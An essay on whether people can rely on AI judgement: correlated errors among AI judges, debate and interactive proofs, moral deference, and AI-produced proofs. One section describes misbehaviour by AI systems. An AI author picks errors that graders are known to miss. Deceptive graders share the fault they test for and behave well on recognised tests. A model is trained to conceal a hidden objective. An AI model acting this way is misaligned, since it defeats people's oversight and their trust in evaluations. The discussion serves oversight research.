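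Choosing a reviewer from another company is not a reliable remedy for shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which had 21 judge configurations check product labels, errors were more correlated within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34). But Kohli found hardly any difference, and the three most similar pairs in that panel each combined models from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the first judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with another kind of model built for such judgements.

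Some evidence suggests that different AI judges make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient. But low overlap doesn't mean the errors are uncorrelated. If overlap means the errors that two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two independent judges that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time would overlap by about 5 per cent, and two that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time would overlap by about 18 per cent. The overlap figures therefore can't show whether the models' errors are correlated unless we also know how often each model errs.

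Shared errors also distort the marks that AI judges give. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that, as a result, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. Judges also underrate more accurate models by marking their correct answers as wrong, which makes them poorly suited to reviewing work beyond their own ability.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond that level. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B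 judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.

Most of these experiments use short questions, and none measures how often two reviewers miss the same gap in a research proof. Their error rates also combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Still, I don't expect proofs to be an exception, because nobody has offered a reason why they would be.

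A weaker reviewer can sometimes be the better second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones, which were right about two thirds of the time. When two reviewers miss errors at different rates, m₁ and m₂, both miss with probability

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose one reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If a second, equally good reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, about 6 per cent of errors get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 34 per cent but the correlation is 0.07, about 4.4 per cent get past both. The weaker reviewer would also raise many false alarms, which someone would have to sort through. The advantage of adding a less correlated reviewer can disappear if the reviewers simply vote. The three frontier judges reached 93.3 per cent by majority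 vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had probably written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. The evidence is also weak, since Song is the sole author and had to discard one set of records whose origin was uncertain.

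### How a weak checker can test a stronger mind

So far, the reviewer has had to follow the argument, but a checker can sometimes test a claim without being able to see what makes it true. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her a ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them.

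If the balls differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right in each round. A bluffer's chance of being right in all twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. So if she answers correctly every time, he can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't tell which is red.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the general theory of such exchanges in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). In an interactive proof, a prover can convince the checker of a true claim but will almost always fail to convince it of a false one, whatever it tries. In *IP = PSPACE* (1992), Adi Shamir showed that a checker with little time can use such a proof to test the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even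 if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

Shamir's method, like Stepanov's, relies on the limit on how many zeros a polynomial can have. Suppose a prover claims that two complicated polynomials of degree 12 are the same. If they aren't, their difference has at most 12 zeros, so they agree at no more than 12 points. The checker picks one of a million numbers at random and compares the polynomials' values at that number. A false claim has at most a 12 in a million chance of passing, and the checker doesn't have to understand either polynomial.

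These guarantees don't depend on the prover's honesty or intelligence. But they only cover claims with a precise mathematical form, which a proof assistant may be able to check anyway. There is no known randomized test that separates a sound prose argument from a subtly mistaken one, or a good diagnosis from a bad one.

The colour-blind man asks questions whose answers he already knows, and this part of his trick carries over. A person can plant errors in proofs and see whether an AI reviewer finds them. This gives an estimate of m, and trying several reviewers on the same errors gives an estimate of r. The method works only as far as the planted errors resemble real ones, so Ospanov and colleagues built a procedure in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own false proofs to make them more deceptive.

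### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge arguments they couldn't assess alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one, so the judge can rely on the opposing system, which has an incentive to find flaws, to point them out.

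For example, suppose two AI systems debate the result of a thousand-step calculation before a judge. One system states the result, and the other says it is wrong. The first must then state the value it had reached halfway. If the second accepts that value, the error lies in the second half, and if not, it lies in the first. They keep halving the disputed part, and after ten rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks. The judge needs to understand that step and the rules of the debate, but not the rest of the calculation. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate can in theory settle the same large class of questions as Shamir's interactive proofs.

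Debate can narrow down to an error only if at least one debater knows where it is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this difficulty the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but doesn't know which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails, so the debate can't narrow down to the error.

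Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to name the false one. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one needs. Their result assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Many long mathematical proofs aren't stable in this sense, because one false step can invalidate them.

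Experiments give debate moderate support. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the judges mainly lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could supply some of it by quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the same year that the benefit over answering directly was much less consistent when the judge was a weaker model that could see everything the debaters saw.

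In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims about 10 per cent more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after consulting one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, gives less reassuring estimates of how often a weaker system successfully oversees one that is 400 points stronger on the Elo scale. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only about 10 per cent when it had to detect a backdoor hidden in code.

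Debate also doesn't eliminate correlated errors. Rewarding a system for finding its opponent's mistakes makes it search harder, but it won't object to a mistake it would make itself. If the debaters share a blind spot, the judge won't hear any dispute about the faulty step.

### When the checker may have the fault it is looking for

Using one AI system to check another is most troubling in AI safety research, where the researchers may be AI systems. Chen Yueh-Han and others at Anthropic published a study of automated researchers in August 2026. Suppose that one AI system devises a test for whether models deceive their users, and a second system grades the work. If training has made both systems slightly deceptive, the grader may have the fault that the test is supposed to find, whereas a mistake in a proof about primes has nothing to do with the reviewer's character.

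The correlation may then be close to 1 for this fault, even if it is low for ordinary errors, because both systems acquired the fault in the same way. The errors may also be deliberate. If each of two graders misses 10 per cent of errors with a correlation of 0.5, an accidental error gets past both of them 5.5 per cent of the time. An author that knew the graders' weaknesses and wanted to deceive them would choose an error from that 5.5 per cent and succeed nearly every time. A deceptive grader could also do well on planted errors when it recognised a test, which would make people's estimate of m too low.

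None of this shows that current systems behave this way. But even without any intent to deceive, a panel can't expose a fault that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging many judges removes the errors peculiar to each one but not the errors they have in common. Disagreement doesn't reveal the common errors either, because the judges agree on those items. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of 130 models became more similar as the models became more capable, a trend that would make panels less reliable. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and they don't claim to know the cause.

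The best reply is that people or formal methods can check some of the links in the chain. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal mistakes that the AI judges share. People can also recheck a random sample of the work that the judges accepted. If 1 per cent of that work were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 pieces would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding none is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, provided that people can recognise the faults.

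Where people can't be sure of that, they can plant a fault themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. People can test a method that an AI system invents in the same way. The people who planted the objective know the right answer, so the result doesn't depend on an AI grader's opinion.

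Kallel and El Louadi argue that such a chain must always end with a person, because no formal check can establish that a formal statement expresses an informal question. This means the chain must end in an informal judgement, but not necessarily a human one, since a language model can also compare a formal statement with an informal one. The better reason to end with a person is that people's mistakes have different origins from a model's, so they are likely to be less correlated with a model's mistakes than another model's would be.

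Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, worry about a similar regress, in which people check machines with other machines that they can't check either. They propose that every proof come in versions suited to different verifiers, with limits on how much effort each version takes and how much meaning it loses. A person might read a summary of the main idea while machines check billions of small steps, with cryptographic fingerprints standing in for the parts left out. But a fingerprint only shows that nobody has altered those parts, not that they are correct. Yu and Jia concede that there is no standard way to measure how much meaning a summary loses.

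How far anchoring can go depends on the claim. If a safety result rests on a calculation, a proof assistant can check it, and if it rests on an experiment, people can repeat the experiment. The hardest claims to anchor are about how a system will behave in situations nobody can stage, such as having far more power than it does now. People can plant a fault in today's models and see whether a method finds it, but they have to infer that the method would also find a fault that arose by itself in a more capable system. If only AI systems can assess that inference, any errors they share matter most there, because people have no trusted answers to compare theirs with.

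## When may people rely on an understanding they do not share?

Nobody has time to understand the reasons for everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that relativity theory is correct. He had no evidence of his own for any of these beliefs. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he doubted he could ever get any for relativity.

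### Why relying on experts can be rational

Suppose A has good evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A does, perhaps because A has studied the question for twenty years. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or understand it. B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B can also rely on someone who relies on A, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

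Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd if people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, because their beliefs would then become less rational as their society learned more. He also thinks it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on a heart condition and overrules the cardiologist replaces a well-founded belief with a worse one. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig makes an important exception for patients who have reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

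Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 sightings of a rare kind of particle. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups sorted through more than two million pictures. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or else only the group knows it.

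In this argument, A must have reasons but doesn't have to be human. An AI system that has the abilities that make up understanding can plausibly take A's place. If a system lacks those abilities, people may still be right to rely on it, as they rely on a thermometer, which has no reasons for its readings. They trust thermometers because the readings have turned out to be correct. So people can justify relying on an AI system either with evidence that its reasons are good or with evidence only that its answers are usually right.

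### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig thought that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has to suspend judgement or pick a side on grounds that aren't rational. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is a little more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have for trusting one expert over another: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, and some of this evidence is worth much less when the expert is an AI system.

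Novices can seldom judge an expert's premises, but they can follow how a debate goes. Goldman thinks a novice has some reason to believe that an expert who answers every objection knows more than an opponent who leaves several unanswered. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. This is a serious problem with language models, which can answer almost any objection quickly and smoothly, whether or not the answer is right. Their stated reasons may also have little to do with how they reached their answers, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way. *The AI Black Box* distinguishes medical problems that a system can solve only by writing out its reasoning from simpler ones, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, where explaining is just a learned habit. An AI system's arguments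 are therefore good evidence mainly for people expert enough to check them.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The guru's belief in a claim supports it to the extent that he is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. A novice who began with even odds should now be 75 per cent confident. If a second, independent expert with the same reliability agreed, the odds would be multiplied by 3 again, giving 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But a follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false. A follower's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1, and the novice's confidence should stay at 75 per cent however many followers there are.

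David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight. For example, if a guru's followers chose him carefully from many candidates, their choice is evidence that he is reliable. A similar point could apply to AI systems if specialists have compared several and settled on one. Agreement between copies of the same model still provides almost no evidence, and different models also share many of their errors.

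Credentials are less reliable evidence of understanding for a language model than for a person, since a model can pass an exam designed for people and still misapply the concepts being tested. But a novice can still ask specialists who have tried the system on difficult cases what they think of it. The novice then relies on human experts to judge the machine, which is an ordinary case of Hardwig's longer chain.

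Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Anyone can be similarly suspicious of an AI company's claims about its own product. It is much harder for a novice to find out whether training has biased the system itself, for example towards telling users what they want to hear, because the system has no financial interests to disclose.

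Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could assess one. He answers that some claims are beyond novices at first but easy for them to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs work, or a doctor who picks an effective drug from tens of thousands.

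A track record is the kind of evidence that carries over best to AI systems, and it is often easier to collect for them than for people. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on a thousand old cases, which a juror can't do with an expert witness. The old cases must not have been in the program's training data, or the test may only measure its memory. The results also apply only to the version tested. Goldman lets a proven expert's reputation extend to the people the expert trained, but a developer's next model may have lost some of the abilities of the last one.

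*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's problem, because novices can't reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing the experts either. That may well be right about a layperson watching two professors argue, but it is less convincing when somebody has counted how many of thousands of past predictions came true.

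### What testimony can pass on

Many philosophers think that an expert's word can give people knowledge but not understanding. Duncan Pritchard's example is a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The son knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down. He has to see that connection for himself. Linda Zagzebski says a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand.

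Kenneth Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, thinks this view seems right only because philosophers concentrate on things that are hard to understand. Someone who has played a few simple videogames can learn to play Pong from the sentence "move the paddle to hit the square". Making sense of the sentence already involves seeing the connection. What is easy to understand also depends on the listener. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes lets a strong batter walk to first base on purpose. A regular spectator who hears that the next batter is weak understands why at once, while a newcomer would need to learn some rules and strategy first.

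If Boyd is right, an AI system's explanations will often give specialists understanding and everyone else only knowledge. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is probably cancer because its border has become irregular may understand immediately why. Her patient, reading the same sentence, learns only that the mole is probably cancer and that the border is part of the reason.

In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) argues that pupils can come to understand a phenomenon from a teacher who doesn't understand it herself, as long as she understands the theory that explains it. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who privately believes that global warming is natural, but who has studied the standard theory carefully and explains to her pupils how greenhouse gases cause warming. By the same reasoning, an AI system might help people understand a phenomenon without fully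 understanding it itself. But Lilith's pupils still have to make the connections themselves. People who simply accept a system's answer get knowledge at best, so whether they may rely on it depends on whether knowledge is enough for what they want to do.

### Medicine often works without explanations

In medicine, knowing that a treatment works has often been enough, without understanding why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain why a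 bridge will stand. Causes in medicine are less well understood. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, often despite a plausible theory of why they should work.

London also points out that relying on explanations has killed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they had a theory that it would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another trial gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because more participants taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London thinks doctors should care most about whether careful tests show that a treatment or diagnosis works, and calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer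 a simpler system to an available, more accurate one without evidence of some other benefit to patients.

He adds that doctors are often opaque themselves. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they rely on associations they may be unable to explain. Replacing the machine with a person therefore may not restore the missing explanation. Still, a doctor can usually say something about what would change her mind, and colleagues can question her about it.

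Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why making a system more transparent may not help. Suppose a program detects skin cancer, but nobody can follow how. Its developers add a second program that shades the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. Unless the doctor can follow the second program, she faces the same problem again, because she cannot tell whether the shading shows what the first program did. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the grounds for trust have to come from outside the algorithm, from evidence that it produces reliable results, a view they call computational reliabilism. It resembles Goldman's appeal to track records, with a machine in place of the expert.

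One objection is that a track record may not hold for new cases. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die better than its rivals did, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. The predictions were accurate for patients who had received the usual care, but would have become inaccurate once the hospital used them to change that care. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who studied the problem, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

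A record can also mislead when a test is used on a different group of people. Take a test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has cancer, about 69 per cent of the people it flags have the disease. If the same test screens a town where one person in a hundred has cancer, the figure falls to about 8 per cent. People can rely on the test without understanding how it works, but they do have to understand where its record comes from and how the new patients differ from the old ones.

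Another objection is that patients are owed reasons. A reliable system might recommend surgery for a singer with throat cancer because surgery gives the best chance of survival, but the singer might accept a somewhat lower chance to keep her voice. A record of correct predictions can't show which option is better for her. Durán and Jongsma accept this kind of point, saying that reliable results can justify a doctor's belief but aren't enough to justify acting on it, so doctors still have to deliberate. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

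But the singer's objection doesn't show that the system has to be explainable. She needs to know how likely each treatment is to work, what it would do to her voice, and that the system ranked treatments only by survival. Her surgeon can tell her all of this without knowing how the system calculates its predictions, just as doctors could describe the benefits and risks of aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

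### Courts and public offices owe people reasons

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. A patient can usually refuse the treatment or see another doctor, but someone who applies for benefits or stands trial can't take the case to a different state. Her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to those who make the decisions. To do this, people need to know which rules an institution applies so that they can plan around them, and how it applied them so that they can challenge mistakes. They also need to know what the rules are for, because a rule can be bad even if officials apply it perfectly.

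Suppose a benefits office uses a system whose fraud warnings are right 95 per cent of the time. A warning is an excellent reason to look at a claimant's file but a poor reason to stop her payments, because she has no way to dispute it. If the office says she had a job she didn't declare, she can show that the job belonged to someone with the same name, but if the office gives only the warning, she can't show that it is among the 5 per cent that are wrong.

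Anyone may rely on a prediction if there is good evidence, such as a track record, that it is probably right. But to justify a decision to the person it affects, the decision-maker has to give reasons that the person can examine and answer. A system that produced only verdicts would not provide those reasons, even if it never made a mistake.

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges may consider such scores but must also give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. This rule seems right, but it may be hard to follow. Durán and Jongsma, who describe COMPAS as highly accurate, mention studies showing that it has influenced judges' decisions for the worse.

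The reasons in a written judgment may not be what actually moved the judge, and in that respect they are often no better than a language model's. They are still useful, because a higher court can reject them and lawyers can demand that the judge apply the same standard to the next defendant. An AI system could write reasons that serve this purpose too. But its decision would then have to be overturned if the reasons were bad, however accurate its past verdicts had been.

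A more practical objection is that requiring explanations may make decisions less accurate, and inaccurate decisions hurt people too. Vredenburgh thinks the loss of accuracy is tolerable, but that surely depends on its size. If explaining its refusals meant that an office wrongly refused a thousand more families, many of those families would choose the opaque system.

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of human involvement. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override its output or stop it. The article doesn't require them to understand how the system reached each result, so it would allow the kind of reliance that London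 defends. Its requirements are still considerable, because overseers can't know when to override a system unless they keep enough professional skill to disagree with it.

Article 86 covers most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act, including those used in hiring, credit, benefits and policing. People can ask an organisation to explain a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but it doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. The courts will have to settle whether "main elements" means the actual reasons for the decision or only a generic statement.

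The requirements of Article 14 don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it protects people only against high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect at the same time as the postponed duties, so Article 86 may have little effect before then.

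European data protection law already gives some people a similar right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not count as one. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. She could use this to correct an error or improve her chances next time, without anyone having to understand every calculation in the program.

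### Should anyone defer about right and wrong?

Moral judgement is harder to hand over, because the reasons seem to matter even when nobody asks for them. Alison Hills, whose list of six abilities describes understanding why something is so, gives an example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

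Hills thinks this leaves out several things that matter. Eleanor can't justify her choice to anyone except by pointing to her friend. She won't know what to think about eggs or leather unless she asks again. And if she gives up meat, she does the right thing without responding to what makes it right. We admire people more when they help a stranger because the stranger is in pain than when they help because an adviser recommended it.

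David Enoch replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that this view puts the person making the decision ahead of the people it could harm. Suppose that you must decide whether to support a war and know that you usually misjudge such questions, while a friend usually gets them right. Working it out yourself would increase the risk that innocent people will die for the sake of your own moral achievement, so Enoch thinks you should defer. He can accept that something is missing when you do, but he thinks protecting the possible victims matters more than your wish to understand. Paulina Sliwa makes the milder point in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that decent people ask for moral advice all the time, and that someone who does so because she wants to act rightly deserves credit for it.

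Enoch's argument is convincing if you know that your friend is more reliable, but this is hard to know about an AI system. People in Santa Fe will see whether the eclipse darkens the sky, but no later event lets everyone see that a war was unjust or that eating meat is wrong. Sarah McGrath has argued that this lack of an independent check makes it hard to identify moral experts of any kind. Developers could test whether a system's moral verdicts match those of most people, or of philosophers, but a high score would show only that it agrees with them. With a friend, we at least have years of watching how she treats people.

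A system can still be useful to Eleanor without being her moral authority. It might tell her how farmers keep chickens and what researchers know about whether chickens feel pain. These are factual claims backed by evidence, and she can rely on them much as she relies on her doctor. It could also give her an argument that causing pain for a slightly better dinner is wrong. Arguments like this are often easy to follow, so Boyd's point applies. Once Eleanor sees why the pain matters, she can answer for her choice herself, and it doesn't matter whether the argument came from a friend or a machine.

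## Must the one who understands be human?

By Hardwig's argument, people can be justified in believing a theorem because someone else understands it, and that someone doesn't have to be a person. But many mathematicians and philosophers think justified belief isn't enough to make a result part of mathematics, and that at least one human has to understand the proof. The verification requirement calls for a check by "someone who understands" the result, which could mean a person or any sufficiently capable mind.

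Nobody has shown that Claude understands its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as well as an expert would, but suppose it does. If a human must understand the proof, that requirement had not been met in November 2026. But if any capable mind can meet the requirement, Claude's own understanding may have been enough, or at least another system's could have been.

### Answers and solutions

Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguished two notions of proof in *After Math* (2026). A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that experts can grasp, pass on, connect with what they already know and use to make further progress. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having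 some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede argue that we then have an answer but not yet a solution. They compare such a proof to "42", the answer a computer gives to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

A real solution has to be correct as well as intelligible. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about a theorem of Thurston's on three-dimensional spaces. The theorem was a major insight, but its published proofs were so incomplete that they thought it could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for other mathematicians.

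After Alpöge's announcement, they applied this view to the Riemann Hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They say that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another, but in principle any of them could check the proof alone. This argument seems less decisive than their point about ideas, because a very patient person could in principle also check a formal proof by hand and still not know why the theorem is true.

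Whether an argument is intelligible depends on who is reading it, and De Toffoli and Duede have human mathematicians in mind. But any community of thinkers would have the same reasons to want ideas its members can share and build on, so what is special about the human one?

In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* (August 2025), the computer scientist Oded Goldreich says that people who ask whether AI will replace mathematicians picture humans as machines that perform tasks for the benefit of others, and he asks who those others are supposed to be. For a humanist, he says, humans are the aim and not the means, so helping people understand theorems is a goal, and using people to prove theorems is only one way to reach it.

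Goldreich distinguishes between two uses of a proof, convincing us that a claim is true and helping us understand why. Being convinced is enough for claims we merely use. For example, we can take the value of √5, about 2.2360679775, from a computer without understanding why it is correct. But he says we always want to understand why a theorem is true.

But he also criticises people who say they can't be convinced by a proof they don't understand. He doubts that anyone follows that rule, and notes that most mathematicians rely in their own research on results they don't really understand. Someone can fairly find the proof of the four-colour theorem uninteresting because it teaches them nothing, but that is no reason to doubt it. On Goldreich's view, then, a machine could certify every theorem and mathematicians would still have their main work to do.

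### Tao's rule of thumb

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI systems will soon be able to do a reasonable share of mathematical research. He then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems.

Tao first proposes the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. This would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so its authors must also communicate it clearly. Even a clear proof achieves little if nobody takes it up, so other mathematicians have to digest and accept it. Finally, the result should become part of the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. When people did all the work, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others.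 Tao expects AI to break this link, because a system built to produce solutions can do so without helping with the other stages.

So his rule of thumb is that a result should not appear in a journal unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

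This doesn't cast doubt on verified theorems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay prompted by the Navier–Stokes announcement, defends the rule by separating whether a statement is true, which the formal certificate settles, from whether it is "yet mathematics", which the community's acceptance settles. The essay adds that mathematicians can withhold acceptance without creating a new institution, because judging proofs is the one thing they have coordinated on for three centuries.

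Under the rule, Alpöge would have had to wait in November, since by his own account he could not yet have given the talk. Waiting has a drawback, but mathematicians could reduce it by recording a theorem as verified while it still lacks an explanation. Tao himself lists a registry of formalized proofs among the new kinds of infrastructure that already exist.

The rule is harder to defend for a proof that no human could ever explain. Calling a proof "incomplete" suggests that more work would complete it. No amount of work would let a human explain this proof, so under the rule it would stay incomplete even though nothing in it is missing.

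### Does a proof need human engagement?

Weatherall and Wolfson go further than Tao. An anonymous reviewer argued that a well-written AI proof of a difficult conjecture must be worth more than one by a lone genius who never shares it. They agreed, because mathematics is a group activity. But they insisted that even a perfectly sound AI proof would be "of no value at all" unless it stimulated human mathematicians the way a colleague's work does.

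On this view, the value of a proof comes from what mathematicians do in producing and using it, so a mistaken proof can do more for mathematics than a correct one that nobody can use. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs* launched algebraic topology despite being full of errors. One of his false claims led to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture earned four Fields Medals, one of which the winner declined.

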